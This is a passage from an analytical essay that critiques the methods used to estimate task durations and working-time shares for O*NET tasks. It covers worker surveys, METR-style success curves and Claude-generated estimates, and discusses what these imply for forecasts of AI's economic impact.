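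Bouquet and Sheffi also argue that frequency must matter more than duration, because yearly task counts range from 1 to 2,080 while durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. They give no source for that limit. Martin and Monahan's two examples, a task that takes five minutes each hour and an annual report that takes several days, differ in duration by a factor of several hundred. Workers also report durations from minutes to days when researchers ask them directly.

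Even if no task lasted more than ten times as long as another, frequency would not be the dominant factor in every occupation. The highest frequency category is 2,080 times the lowest, but few tasks have an average near either end because workers in the same occupation give different answers. Among farm labor contractors, the most frequent task occurs only four times as often as the least frequent. If taking workers to a site lasted five times as long as each of the other tasks, its share of working time would rise from 6% to 24%, going from the smallest share to the largest.

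Bouquet and Sheffi's last check compares their shares with wages. Hourly pay is about 6% higher for each standard deviation increase in how concentrated an occupation's shares are in a few tasks. When tasks are weighted by O*NET's importance ratings instead, more concentrated occupations pay about 4% less. Frequency ratings therefore contain information about jobs that importance ratings don't, but a link with pay can't show whether the shares measure hours. Unlike Bouquet and Sheffi, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated task durations, and they found that ranking tasks by frequency alone gave a very different order from ranking them by share of time.

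Bouquet and Sheffi consider it a priority to check durations against time-use data. They suggest using the ATUS, but it is unsuitable because it has only one code for work.

### Where the shares are used

Bouquet and Sheffi used their shares to estimate how much work language models could affect. They calculated that 15% of labor input goes to tasks that workers could do in half the time or less with a chatbot alone, and another 42% to tasks that would also require specialized software to achieve that saving. The second group accounts for a larger share of wages, 51%, because its tasks are more common in well-paid jobs.

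A newer index of AI exposure also uses these shares. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven language models rate each O*NET task by whether AI could at least halve the time it takes. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could achieve that alone, one half if it would need additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by Bouquet and Sheffi's shares. In the version calibrated to use of Anthropic's Claude, 30.1 million American workers, or 23%, are in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The number ranges from 8.6 million to 45.0 million depending on the score given to tasks that need additional software or image interpretation.

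Mouchel and colleagues describe the shares as an approximation of how working time is divided, and for some occupations the approximation could change whether exposure is above 0.5. Suppose a job consisted of only the 5-minute and 16-hour tasks. If a chatbot could halve the time for only the short task, the job's exposure would be 0.97 with frequency shares and 0.14 with actual time shares. If it could halve the time for only the long task, the scores would be 0.03 and 0.86. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel in a national total, but a worker looking up one occupation would see the full error for that occupation.

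## Asking workers how long tasks take

The obvious way to find out how long a task takes is to ask the people who do it. Researchers can ask about one specific instance of the task, a typical instance, or the share of the week it takes up. Asking about a specific instance helps because it defines what counts as doing the task once, which an O*NET task statement leaves open.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech asked workers how long specific instances of tasks take. They wanted to know how quickly AI success falls as tasks get longer. The July 2026 version uses 60,845 evaluations of AI answers to tasks based on 6,648 O*NET statements, up from about 17,000 evaluations in the March version. By their count, OpenAI's related GDPval project covers about a tenth as many occupations.

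### From task statements to task instances

The researchers started with 18,786 task statements and had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only language model could save on each. The prompt told it to assume a worker of average skill and no change in the quality of the work. GPT-4 chose among five bands, from "10% or less" to "more than 75%", and the researchers kept the 11,768 tasks (63%) above the lowest band. Eloundou's exposure scheme requires a 50% saving, so this sample includes many more tasks that are only partly text-based. It still leaves out most physical work. The prompt gave surgery and hands-on equipment repair as examples of tasks to exclude, so the durations for mechanics and nurses are mostly for planning and paperwork.

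GPT-5, a later model, then wrote six instances of each task. Each instance had to describe one coherent situation in no more than 150 words, at a difficulty suited to an experienced worker. A good answer had to fit on three pages. GPT-5 then rejected instances that called for anything other than text, depended on missing information or covered too little of the O*NET task. It rewrote rejected instances up to ten times. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that still didn't have enough valid instances, which left 11,536 tasks with 69,216 instances. The July version covers the roughly 12,000 instances that workers had evaluated by then.

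These rules make it cheap to test many language models, but they also limit how long an instance can be. Some jobs take months because the worker has to find information, wait for colleagues' comments and revise. A 150-word prompt can't supply everything needed for such a job.

### Who answered, and what they reported

The researchers recruited evaluators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Evaluators had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation, far less than the five years that METR's testers average. Each evaluator chose a task from a list for their occupation, read one instance of it and checked that the instance was clear, realistic and representative. If it wasn't, they received another instance.

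The participant then rated five AI answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge them, without knowing that AI had written them. The study counts a score of 7 or more as success, meaning that the manager would accept the answer without edits as at least "minimally sufficient". Participants also reported how long the instance takes, how difficult it is and how often the task comes up in their job. The researchers removed people who failed more than one of four attention checks, rushed, gave repetitive ratings or reported implausible times. In all, they discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

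Mertens and colleagues don't print the wording of the question about time. They label the responses "time required to complete task instance", so it's unclear whether participants gave their own time or a typical colleague's, and whether they included waiting. Nearly all participants responded after reading the five AI answers, which were meant to be at most 700 words each. Seeing several short, finished answers could make a task seem quicker than it is.

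The median duration was 2.75 hours. A tenth of the answers were half an hour or less, and another tenth were 25 hours or more. The mean was 10.6 hours, nearly four times the median, because of a small number of very long tasks. These examples show what participants were timing:

| Reported duration | O*NET task | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Preparing checks with meal costs and taxes | Write three separate checks for a party of five, with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates |
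| 30 minutes | Helping students outside class | Outline a 30-minute video call with a student who is revising a literary analysis |
| 4 hours | Creating project status presentations | Prepare 10 to 12 slides on a software project that is running three weeks late |
| 1 week | Developing executive potential among junior employees | Design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees |

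In the second example, the participant seems to have given the length of the call, which is 30 minutes. The AI only had to write an outline for the call, which could take a teacher more or less time. A participant who answered "a week" for the leadership program was probably thinking of the work needed to design a program for a real company, while the AI wrote a description of at most 700 words. The reported durations may therefore be reasonable estimates for the underlying jobs but poor measures of the work the AI had to do.

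The longest durations may also be overstated because of how the study converts days and weeks to hours. The study puts the 99th percentile at about five days, and its fitted curve implies that a day means 24 hours, so five days is 120 hours, or three ordinary working weeks. If a participant wrote "one week", meaning 40 hours of work, and the analysis converted this to 168 hours, the duration would be about four times too long.

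### How success changes with task length

To relate success to duration, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve of the same kind as METR's:

log-odds of success = 1.017 − 0.269 × log₁₀(minutes)

For the median task, 165 minutes long, the formula gives a success rate of 60%, which is also the average across all evaluations. The second coefficient is the success–duration slope. When the researchers fitted METR's data, they obtained a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. The table shows what the two slopes imply for an AI system that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks:

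| Task length | Success with slope −0.27 | Success with slope −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

The gap is probably wider for individual AI systems, since the ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons implies a slope of about −2. The −1.08 figure probably comes from pooling systems of very different ability, which flattens the combined curve. In the MIT data, by contrast, the curves for individual models are mostly no steeper than the pooled curve.

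The study's title refers to this difference. Progress is like a crashing wave when the curve is steep, because models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding within a short time. With a flat curve, success improves a little on tasks of every length, like a rising tide. Models released in 2025 had almost the same slope as older ones but did better on both short and long tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters had a steeper slope than smaller ones (−0.32 compared with −0.23) because their advantage was greatest on short tasks.

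A time horizon is a poor summary of a curve this flat. For the best models of mid-2025, the study's coefficients imply an 80% horizon of less than five minutes and a 50% horizon of roughly 1,300 hours, which is far longer than almost any task in the survey. Neither number would help an employer decide which tasks to give to AI.

### Differences between job families

O*NET groups occupations into job families. The survey covers 22 of them, and both durations and slopes vary widely:

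| Job family | Average duration (hours) | Success rate | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.9 | 65.5% | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 | 55.1% | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 | 55.6% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Management | 16.8 | 56.0% | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Business and financial operations | 13.7 | 55.6% | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 | 63.9% | −0.14 | 0.07 |
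| Healthcare practitioners | 3.8 | 64.9% | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Healthcare support | 1.3 | 68.0% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Legal | 10.1 | 49.8% | 0.07 | 0.20 |

In half of the families, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but length may still matter there. The legal estimate, for example, comes from only 600 evaluations by about 120 people, and its 95% confidence interval, from about −0.32 to 0.46, includes the overall slope. The evidence against a steep slope is stronger, because no family's interval reaches −1.08, even in farming, fishing and forestry, which has only 175 evaluations.

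Part of the overall slope also reflects differences between occupations. Engineers have longer tasks than healthcare assistants, and AI does worse on engineers' tasks, but the reason may be something other than length. When the researchers compared tasks only within occupations, the slope shrank from −0.24 to −0.17. Both estimates adjust for participants' age, education and other characteristics. The within-occupation slope is more relevant to a forecaster who wants to know which of an accountant's tasks AI will manage first, and it suggests that duration is only a weak guide.

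### The projection to 2030

To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues restricted the data to the best models available in each quarter and added the release date to the formula:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023)

For a 90-minute task, this gives a success rate of about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 and 71% in the third quarter of 2025. Each year adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success, regardless of task length. The longest 1% of tasks started at 44% in 2024 and, under the formula, reach about 89% by the beginning of 2030. Overall, the study projects that most text-based tasks will reach success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. The range is 85% to 96% for answers as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for superior answers. The March version had projected 80% to 95% by 2029.

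The formula also gives a doubling time. A year's progress offsets a certain increase in task length, so

doubling time = 0.301 × 0.308 ÷ 0.411 = 0.23 years

or 2.7 months, where 0.301 is the logarithm of 2. This looks faster than METR's four months, but the flat slope accounts for much of the speed. With a slope of −1.08 and the same yearly gain in log-odds, the doubling time would be more than nine months. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate at a given length. By that measure, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

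They call the projection an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, though growth in computing power may slow. The study may also have made AI look weaker than it is, because the newest of the 41 models dates from August 2025 and each model had to answer in a single piece of text, without files or software. But every prompt contained all the information needed, which is rarely true at work. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school, Mertens warns against reading a success rate as the share of tasks that employers could automate today.

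### Why the slope is so much flatter than METR's

Mertens and colleagues consider several explanations. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, which AI almost always completes, and O*NET has nothing so short. But removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only changed the slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Pooling different models can't be the cause either, since the curves for individual models are also flat.

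Errors in the reported durations would flatten the slope (attenuation). The researchers calculate that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap, which they consider implausible. But their simulation treats the reported durations as exact and adds further error to them, so it overstates how large the errors must be. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main source of error, since the slope was −0.267 among participants who passed every attention check and −0.272 among those who failed one. The timing of the question also made little difference. The slope was −0.270 when participants gave durations after reading the AI answers and −0.262 when they gave them before, although the researchers report asking beforehand only in a small pilot.

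The researchers favor a fourth explanation, that the work itself is different. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a definite right answer, while the survey covers many kinds of work in which several answers could be acceptable. They also offer a model of how such differences could affect the slope. Suppose a task of length T requires a chain of N steps without a fatal error, where

N = N₀ × T^γ

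The number of steps an AI system completes before its first fatal error varies between attempts. If the logarithm of that number follows a logistic distribution with spread σ, the slope is −γ/σ. When γ is close to zero, longer tasks hardly need longer chains, so the curve is nearly flat. Debugging has a high γ if each fix depends on the one before. Writing a long staff handbook may have a low γ, since one weak chapter need not spoil the others.

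But computing jobs have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the average, and it should be close to METR's if the type of work were the main reason. This suggests that the design of the test matters more than the occupation. A week-long computing project has a long chain of steps when an AI agent has to build the software and make it run, but not when a model only has to describe a plan in 700 words. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit could only have hurt AI on long tasks and so made the slope steeper. That is true of the limit alone, but choosing tasks with short written answers probably removed much of what makes long projects difficult. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fitted success curves to nine existing benchmarks and could help separate these explanations, but according to the MIT researchers it doesn't report the shapes of the curves.

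Another possible cause is failure on very easy tasks. In work on its own curves, METR (2026) found that a few such failures can flatten a logistic curve a great deal, because the curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks. As a test, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, which made the fitted curve much steeper. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Failures on easy tasks are common in the MIT survey, where about a third of the AI answers to six-minute tasks fell short in 2024, probably in part for reasons unrelated to length.

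Some of those failures may be evaluators' mistakes rather than bad answers. Only one person rated each answer in the survey, whereas METR mostly uses automatic scoring. If evaluators rejected 15% of good answers and accepted 15% of bad ones, the slope near a 50% success rate would shrink by 30%. Mertens and colleagues say that noise in the ratings is unlikely to bias their results much, but random mistakes in a yes-or-no outcome do flatten a logistic curve. Automatic scoring can also be wrong, because it can pass work that people would reject. In a comparison included in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed automatic tests.

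### How accurate people's time estimates are

Participants in the MIT survey did not carry out the tasks whose durations they estimated, so the survey can't show how accurate the estimates are. It also had only about one participant per instance, so it can't show how much workers disagree. METR has better evidence on both points because it timed several people on some of its tasks, and researchers had estimated the durations of some tasks beforehand.

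METR treats each recorded time as the task's true length multiplied by a random error. About 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of advance estimates fall within a factor of four. In natural logarithms, the errors have standard deviations of 0.78 for timed attempts and 1.05 for estimates. A typical estimate is wrong by a factor of two. The times of two skilled people who both complete the same task typically differ by about the same factor, though neither time is a mistake.

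The choice of whose time to measure can also shift every duration in the same direction. In an earlier note, METR (2026) acknowledged that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its testers. It also acknowledged that different conventions for human times could change its horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. One such convention is to leave out failed attempts, which METR did because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if slow workers are more likely to give up, the remaining times are too short.

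Pay can instead push reported times up. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is by someone who wrote tasks for METR's main collection of software problems. The contributor had to recruit a tester, and both of them earned more if the tester reported a longer time. The contributor trusted the tester but disliked the incentive. The contributor also repeated METR's analysis without the tasks whose lengths were only estimates and found almost the same trend in AI progress.

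Rounding adds a much smaller error than choosing the wrong activity to time. Rounding 37 minutes to 30, for example, is an error of only about a fifth. When Mertens and colleagues sorted about 12,000 answers into 100 bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, 18 bins were empty. One would expect such gaps if people answer "30 minutes" or "two hours" rather than 37 minutes or 2.2 hours.

People can also be wrong about whether a change will speed up or slow down their own work. The mathematics education channel 3Blue1Brown cites a METR trial in which software developers expected AI tools to shorten their tasks by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer.

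Random errors also tend to make the longest durations in a dataset too long and the shortest too short, as with reported working hours. METR believes this applies to most of its longest tasks. The effect could be large in the MIT data. If the logarithms of the reported durations follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.5. If participants' errors were as large as those of METR's estimators, about half of the variance would be error. A task reported as 100 hours would then typically take about 18 hours, and one reported as five minutes would take about 26 minutes. Correcting for errors of this size would make the success–duration slope roughly −0.5, which is steeper than the published estimate but still less than half as steep as METR's.

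Asking more people about each instance would make the average estimate more accurate. With errors of that size, the average of 11 independent estimates would fall within a factor of 1.5 of the true length about 80% of the time. Collecting 11 estimates for each instance already in the MIT study would take more than 130,000 responses. But averaging wouldn't remove an error that most participants share, such as timing the video call instead of the outline.

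## Asking language models for hours

A language model can estimate a duration for every task statement in O*NET without anyone having to recruit and pay workers. Researchers have written three kinds of prompt for this, and they produce different quantities:

| Prompt | What the model reads | What it estimates | Check against recorded times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | A conversation in which an AI system did some work | Hours a professional would need for that work | On software tickets, with a different prompt |
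| Task statement | One line from O*NET, with details of the occupation | A range of hours for doing the task once | None |
| Weekly hours | All the task statements for one occupation | Hours a week that a typical worker spends on each task | None |

The transcript and task-statement prompts give instance durations, which forecasts based on time horizons need. The weekly-hours prompt gives time shares.

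### Hours for the work in a conversation

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Tamkin and McCrory, uses 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai. Claude read each transcript and estimated how many hours "a competent professional" would need to do the work the AI had done. Tamkin and McCrory told Claude to assume that this person had the necessary skills, background information and tools, and to write a few sentences of reasoning before giving the number. They then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the median estimate for each task.

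By these estimates, the tasks would take a person about 1.4 hours on average. Management tasks averaged 2.0 hours, legal tasks 1.8 and education tasks 1.7, while food preparation, repair and transportation tasks averaged between 0.3 and 0.5 hours. Claude's longer estimates included 4.5 hours for some curriculum development tasks.

A transcript shows what one instance of a task involved, which a task statement can't do. Tamkin and McCrory point out that writing a report can take five minutes or five days, and that counting report-writing conversations would give both the same weight. But an estimate based on a transcript covers only the part of a job that someone gave to Claude. The food preparation figure, for example, comes from tasks such as planning and pricing menus, and doesn't reflect how long it takes to cook a meal.

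The assumption about background information also affects comparisons between these durations and METR's time horizons. METR's testers start without knowing the project, and in its small experiment such newcomers took many times longer than the code's maintainers. The professional in Anthropic's prompt is more like a maintainer, so Claude's estimate for the same work could be much shorter than the time METR's testers would take.

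Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, used nearly the same prompt on about a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in November 2025. Their mean was 3.1 hours, more than twice the earlier figure, most likely because they averaged differently. Tamkin and McCrory took medians within each O*NET task, which removes the influence of a few very long conversations, while the 3.1 hours seems to be a plain mean across all conversations. If durations within a task follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.26 in natural logarithms, the mean is 2.2 times the median, which would be enough to explain the whole difference.

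### Checking the estimates

Tamkin and McCrory first checked whether small changes to the prompt affected the answers. They ran each of several wordings on 1,800 conversations, asking, for example, about an "employee with appropriate skills" or a "skilled professional". On a logarithmic scale, the correlations between the answers ranged from 0.89 to 0.93.

These correlations show that Claude answers consistently, but only across wordings that mean almost the same thing. A harder test would have compared estimates for an established employee with estimates for someone new to the project, since METR's experiment suggests that their times can differ by a factor of ten. A correlation also can't detect an error that affects all the estimates equally. If one wording doubled every estimate, the correlation would still be perfect.

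A check against real durations used 1,000 software development tickets from open-source projects. Each ticket had a developer's estimate and the time developers had logged. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's model from autumn 2025, read only the title and description, whereas the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar work took.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with logged time | Correlation of logarithms |
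|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten example tickets with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Tamkin and McCrory's conclusion that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers' is fair for the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the tickets. The gap is large for the correlation of logarithms, which also reflects how far apart the durations are. Squaring that correlation shows that the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation and Claude's for 21%. The correlation of logarithms is the relevant measure for forecasts that depend on whether a task takes 5 hours or 50.

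Some of the developers' advantage over Claude may be artificial, because a developer who has promised to finish in four hours has a reason to log about four hours, while Claude's estimates don't affect the time logged.

With ten examples, Claude ranked the tickets by time less accurately, but the correlation of logarithms rose by 0.02. That increase could easily be chance, because each correlation has a standard error of about 0.025 with 1,000 tickets. Ten examples can show a model how long a typical ticket takes, but they contain little information about why one ticket takes longer than another.

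The ticket test also used a different prompt from the one for transcripts. It required only a number, without explanation, and didn't specify who would do the work. Appel and colleagues later compared versions of their prompts with and without written reasoning, and kept the reasoning for time estimates because it substantially improved them. Claude might therefore have done better on the tickets with written reasoning. On the other hand, the tickets come from open-source projects, so some of them and their logged times may have been in Claude's training data.

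No comparable test exists for legal work, teaching or management, where most of Claude's longest estimates fall. Tamkin and McCrory list the lack of real-world validation among their study's limitations. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Claude Sonnet 4, so newer models may be more accurate.

### Compression

On the tickets, Claude's estimates were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. Developers' estimates were skewed in the same way, but less. Claude also overestimated more often than it underestimated.

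The correlations give an idea of how strong the compression is. On a logarithmic scale, the average estimate rises with the actual duration at this rate:

slope = correlation × (spread of the estimates ÷ spread of the actual durations)

If the estimates are as spread out as the actual durations, the slope equals the correlation. If they are less spread out, the slope is lower and the compression is stronger. The table below assumes equal spreads and estimates that are right on average for a two-hour ticket:

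| Actual duration | Average estimate by developers (slope 0.67) | Average estimate by Claude (slope 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 20 hours | 9 hours | 6 hours |
| 200 hours | 44 hours | 17 hours |

A thousandfold range of actual durations becomes a range of about 24 to 1 in Claude's average estimates.

Stretching the estimates to correct for this can make individual estimates worse. Someone who knows little about a ticket should guess close to the average, since an extreme guess is likely to be far off. An estimator that does this well will still underestimate the tickets that turn out to be long. But the tickets it expects to take six hours will take six hours on average, so stretching that estimate to 20 would introduce an error.

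Compression matters more when researchers want to know how many tasks are long. Suppose actual durations have a median of two hours and a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural logarithms, so that about 18% of tasks take more than eight hours. If the estimates have the same median but only 0.46 times the standard deviation, only 2% of them exceed eight hours. A chart of estimated durations can therefore show far too few long tasks even if each estimate is the best possible guess for its task.

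Newer models have the same problem. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 how long experts would need for tasks from two AI benchmarks. Their prompts were much more detailed than Anthropic's ticket prompt, with the full task description and reference points across the expected range of difficulty. For software tasks, the model had to assume an engineer with moderate knowledge of the code and divide the time among investigation, implementation and testing.

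One of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 software issues that people have sorted into four groups: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Both models' estimates covered too narrow a range and didn't separate the longer groups well. The prompt already included reference points, so a few examples don't seem to be enough to correct the narrow range.

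The other benchmark, Cybench, consists of problems from computer security competitions. Both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. This may be partly because Cybench records the time taken by the first team to solve each problem, while the models were asked how long an expert would take. A typical expert would be slower than the fastest team.

Models may also rely on how difficult a description sounds. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models from four families how long they would take to complete 68 tasks themselves. Their estimates were four to seven times too long, often minutes for work that took seconds. Garikaparthi also tested GPT-5 on pairs of tasks designed so that the more complex-sounding task was quicker. GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task 18% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.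 This test was small, and the reported numbers are consistent with two correct answers out of eleven.

These experiments concern the models' own speed, so they don't show how well models estimate human times. The models estimated minutes for work that takes them seconds, which suggests that they were drawing on what they had learned about people. But the same reliance on wording could affect estimates for O*NET tasks, where "develop" and "coordinate" may sound like longer work than "answer" or "record", whatever the task involves.

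### Success rates by estimated duration

Appel and colleagues used Claude's duration estimates to produce something like METR's success curves from ordinary use of Claude. They also used Claude to classify whether each conversation had succeeded, then plotted the success rate for each O*NET task against the estimated time a human would need. They made separate plots for Claude.ai and for the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

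For API tasks, the success rate fell from about 60% for those under an hour to about 45% for those of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the success rate fell more slowly, and the line reached 50% only when extended to about 19 hours. METR's corresponding figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the conversations, was about 2 hours.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the longer horizons. The first is that people on Claude.ai can divide a long job into steps and correct mistakes as they go, whereas METR's agents have to finish on their own. This can't explain the 3.5-hour horizon in the API data, which contain only single requests and responses. The second is that both Claude.ai and API users choose what to bring to Claude and tend to avoid tasks they expect to fail. METR gives every system the same tasks, including ones that users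 would avoid.

How the study measures success may also contribute. METR mostly uses automatic tests, while in this study Claude assessed its own work. Appel and colleagues compared such ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and describe them as directionally accurate. Ratings that accurate can show that long tasks fail more often, but a horizon depends on the exact success rate.

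The flat curves make this a serious weakness. If the API's 60% and 45% apply to tasks of about half an hour and five hours, the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 for a tenfold increase in duration, compared with about 2 for a typical system in METR's data. On a curve this flat, generous ratings that raised the success rate by five percentage points would roughly double the horizon. The same error would lengthen it by about a quarter on METR's steeper curve.

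Differences between users can be just as large. In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier had success rates about five percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was still three to four points after adjusting for the kind of task and, in one version of the analysis, for the model, language use and country. A horizon estimated from usage data can therefore shift with changes in the users, even if the AI stays the same.

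For the same reason, these data can't replace METR's trend. Appel and colleagues warn that a better model might not show a longer horizon, because people might give it harder versions of the same tasks. The average duration is also a poor measure of progress. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the estimated human time per Claude.ai conversation fell by about two minutes, or 1%, although Anthropic had released two more capable models. New users were asking more casual questions, such as ones about sports results and the weather.

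Changes in how people use AI also affect what counts as a task. According to the March report, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many smaller API requests, and the analysis labels them as separate tasks, so a programmer's day of work could appear as dozens of short tasks. In June, Anthropic (2026) said that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and it changed its methods to cover longer sessions. The main text of that report gives no new horizon.

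### Hours for a bare task statement

Usage data cover only the tasks that people bring to AI. A forecast about the whole economy also requires estimating durations for tasks that nobody has yet brought to AI, usually from the O*NET task statement alone.

A team at a 2025 hackathon on the economics of advanced AI asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and inexpensive Google model, how long a person would need for each O*NET task that people can do remotely, excluding all waiting time. The model could decline to give an estimate if the task statement was too vague. The team wanted to know how long an AI system would have to stay on track to do most remote work, and used human working time as a rough measure of the number of steps in a task.

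To calibrate the models' estimates, team members estimated the durations of 100 tasks, using data where they could find any. They then adjusted the prompt and tried different models until the answers were close enough to their own. This could catch absurd answers but not show that the estimates are accurate. If the team members underestimated how long an audit takes, they would have chosen a prompt that produced the same underestimate. Choosing a prompt and testing it on the same 100 tasks also makes the agreement look better than it would on new tasks.

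The model gave a lower and an upper bound for each task. A range suits O*NET statements, which often cover instances of very different lengths. In 90% of cases, the upper bound was no more than ten times the lower one. When the team repeated the question for ambiguous statements, the model's answers tended to alternate among the same few values, perhaps because each value fitted a different reading of the task.

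The model gave much wider ranges for some tasks, such as 40 hours to one year for conducting research and publishing the findings. The team describes this as a 216-fold difference, which implies a year of about 8,640 hours, or 360 days of 24 hours. With a working year of 2,080 hours, the difference would be 52-fold. If the team converted other long tasks the same way, the upper bounds for those tasks are about four times too high.

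The main finding was that people could do about 80% of the tasks in eight hours or less. Few tasks took more than a week, and only a handful took more than six months. But the 80% figure seems to depend on which bound is used. Three quarters of the tasks had a lower bound of a day or less, but the upper bounds for three quarters of them went as high as six days. Fewer than three quarters of the tasks would therefore fit into one working day by the upper bounds.

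Compression could lower the figure further. Suppose Gemini's estimates have the right median but only 0.46 times the true spread, as in the example above. If 80% of the estimates are below eight hours, only about 65% of the actual durations would be that short.

### The forecast for 2026 to 2030

The hackathon team combined its durations with METR's trend, assuming that the 50% time horizon would keep doubling every seven months. AI systems would then reach an eight-hour horizon during 2026. By 2028, less than 20% of remote tasks would be too long for them, and by 2030 almost none would be. The team gives two figures for the share of tasks within reach in 2026, nearly 20% in one place and more than 60% in another. The figures may refer to different bounds or to different times of the year.

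AI systems reached the eight-hour mark early. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. If the hackathon's durations are right, more than 80% of remote tasks already fell within that horizon, about two years ahead of the forecast. The horizon's doubling time had fallen from seven months to about four.

The jobs themselves changed much less. By November 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, and the figure was about the same three months later, when the new models were available. These numbers measure use, which may lag well behind what AI can do. In a survey that Anthropic began in April 2026, about 9,700 Claude users estimated how much of their work AI could do on its own. Even frequent users didn't report that it could do most of their work. But just over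 a third of respondents expected it to manage most or nearly all of their tasks within a year, and nearly six in ten expected it to be able to do a larger share in a year than it could at the time.

This doesn't refute the forecast, because the team said its dates would hold only if task length were the sole obstacle. The forecast also used a 50% success rate, which is too low for most employers, and a horizon measured mainly on software. The result does show that duration alone can predict little. When Claude users explained why AI would never do certain tasks, they mostly mentioned judgment and knowledge of the particular situation.

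The team also calculated that automating 80% of the tasks in the five groups of occupations with the most remote work would be worth $3.72 trillion. This treats 80% of tasks as 80% of pay, which would be right only if short tasks took up as much paid time in total as long ones. Converting a count of tasks into a sum of money requires knowing what share of work time each task takes.

### Hours per week for each task

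Tamkin and McCrory needed to know what share of a job's time each task takes, so that they could combine Claude's estimates of time saved, about 80% for a typical task, into a figure for the whole economy. They gave Claude an occupation's title and its full list of O*NET tasks, and asked how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each. They told Claude not to worry about the total, because they would divide each estimate by it afterward. Claude had to return only the numbers, without any reasoning.

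Claude estimated that computer programmers spend 23% of their working time writing and maintaining code, 15% analyzing and rewriting programs, and smaller shares on testing, documentation and meetings. These shares sound reasonable, but Tamkin and McCrory call them "only approximate", and neither of their checks applies to them. The ticket test gives some evidence of how well Claude can judge how long a piece of work takes, but not of how well it can judge how often that work comes up.

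The O*NET statements in the programmer example also overlap, which no model could fix. An hour spent rewriting a program could count as maintaining code or as rewriting programs, so a model has to divide the hour between the two or count it twice.

Asking about a "typical worker" is also a problem when only some workers do a task. Suppose one in ten workers in an occupation spends 20 hours a week training new staff and the others spend none. The average is two hours a week, which is the number an economist needs, but a typical worker spends no time on training. Rare tasks are hard to estimate because Claude has to convert the time they take into a weekly figure. A yearly report that takes a full week comes to about 46 minutes a week, and the prompt doesn't give Claude O*NET's frequency ratings or any other help with the conversion.

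Appel and colleagues used the same weekly hours, which nobody has checked, to estimate how much of each job Claude could do successfully. Data entry workers ranked near the top even though Claude covered only two of their nine tasks, because one of them, entering data from documents, takes up most of their time. Radiologists also moved up because Claude had high success rates on interpreting images and writing reports. Microbiologists moved down because Claude couldn't do their laboratory work.

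The calculation may also count frequency twice. Appel and colleagues describe each task's weight as its share of working time, adjusted for how often O*NET's respondents say they do the task. But hours per week already reflect frequency. A half-hour task done every weekday and a 2.5-hour task done once a week both take 2.5 hours a week, so they should have equal weight. Multiplying by frequency again would give the daily task five times the weight of the weekly one.

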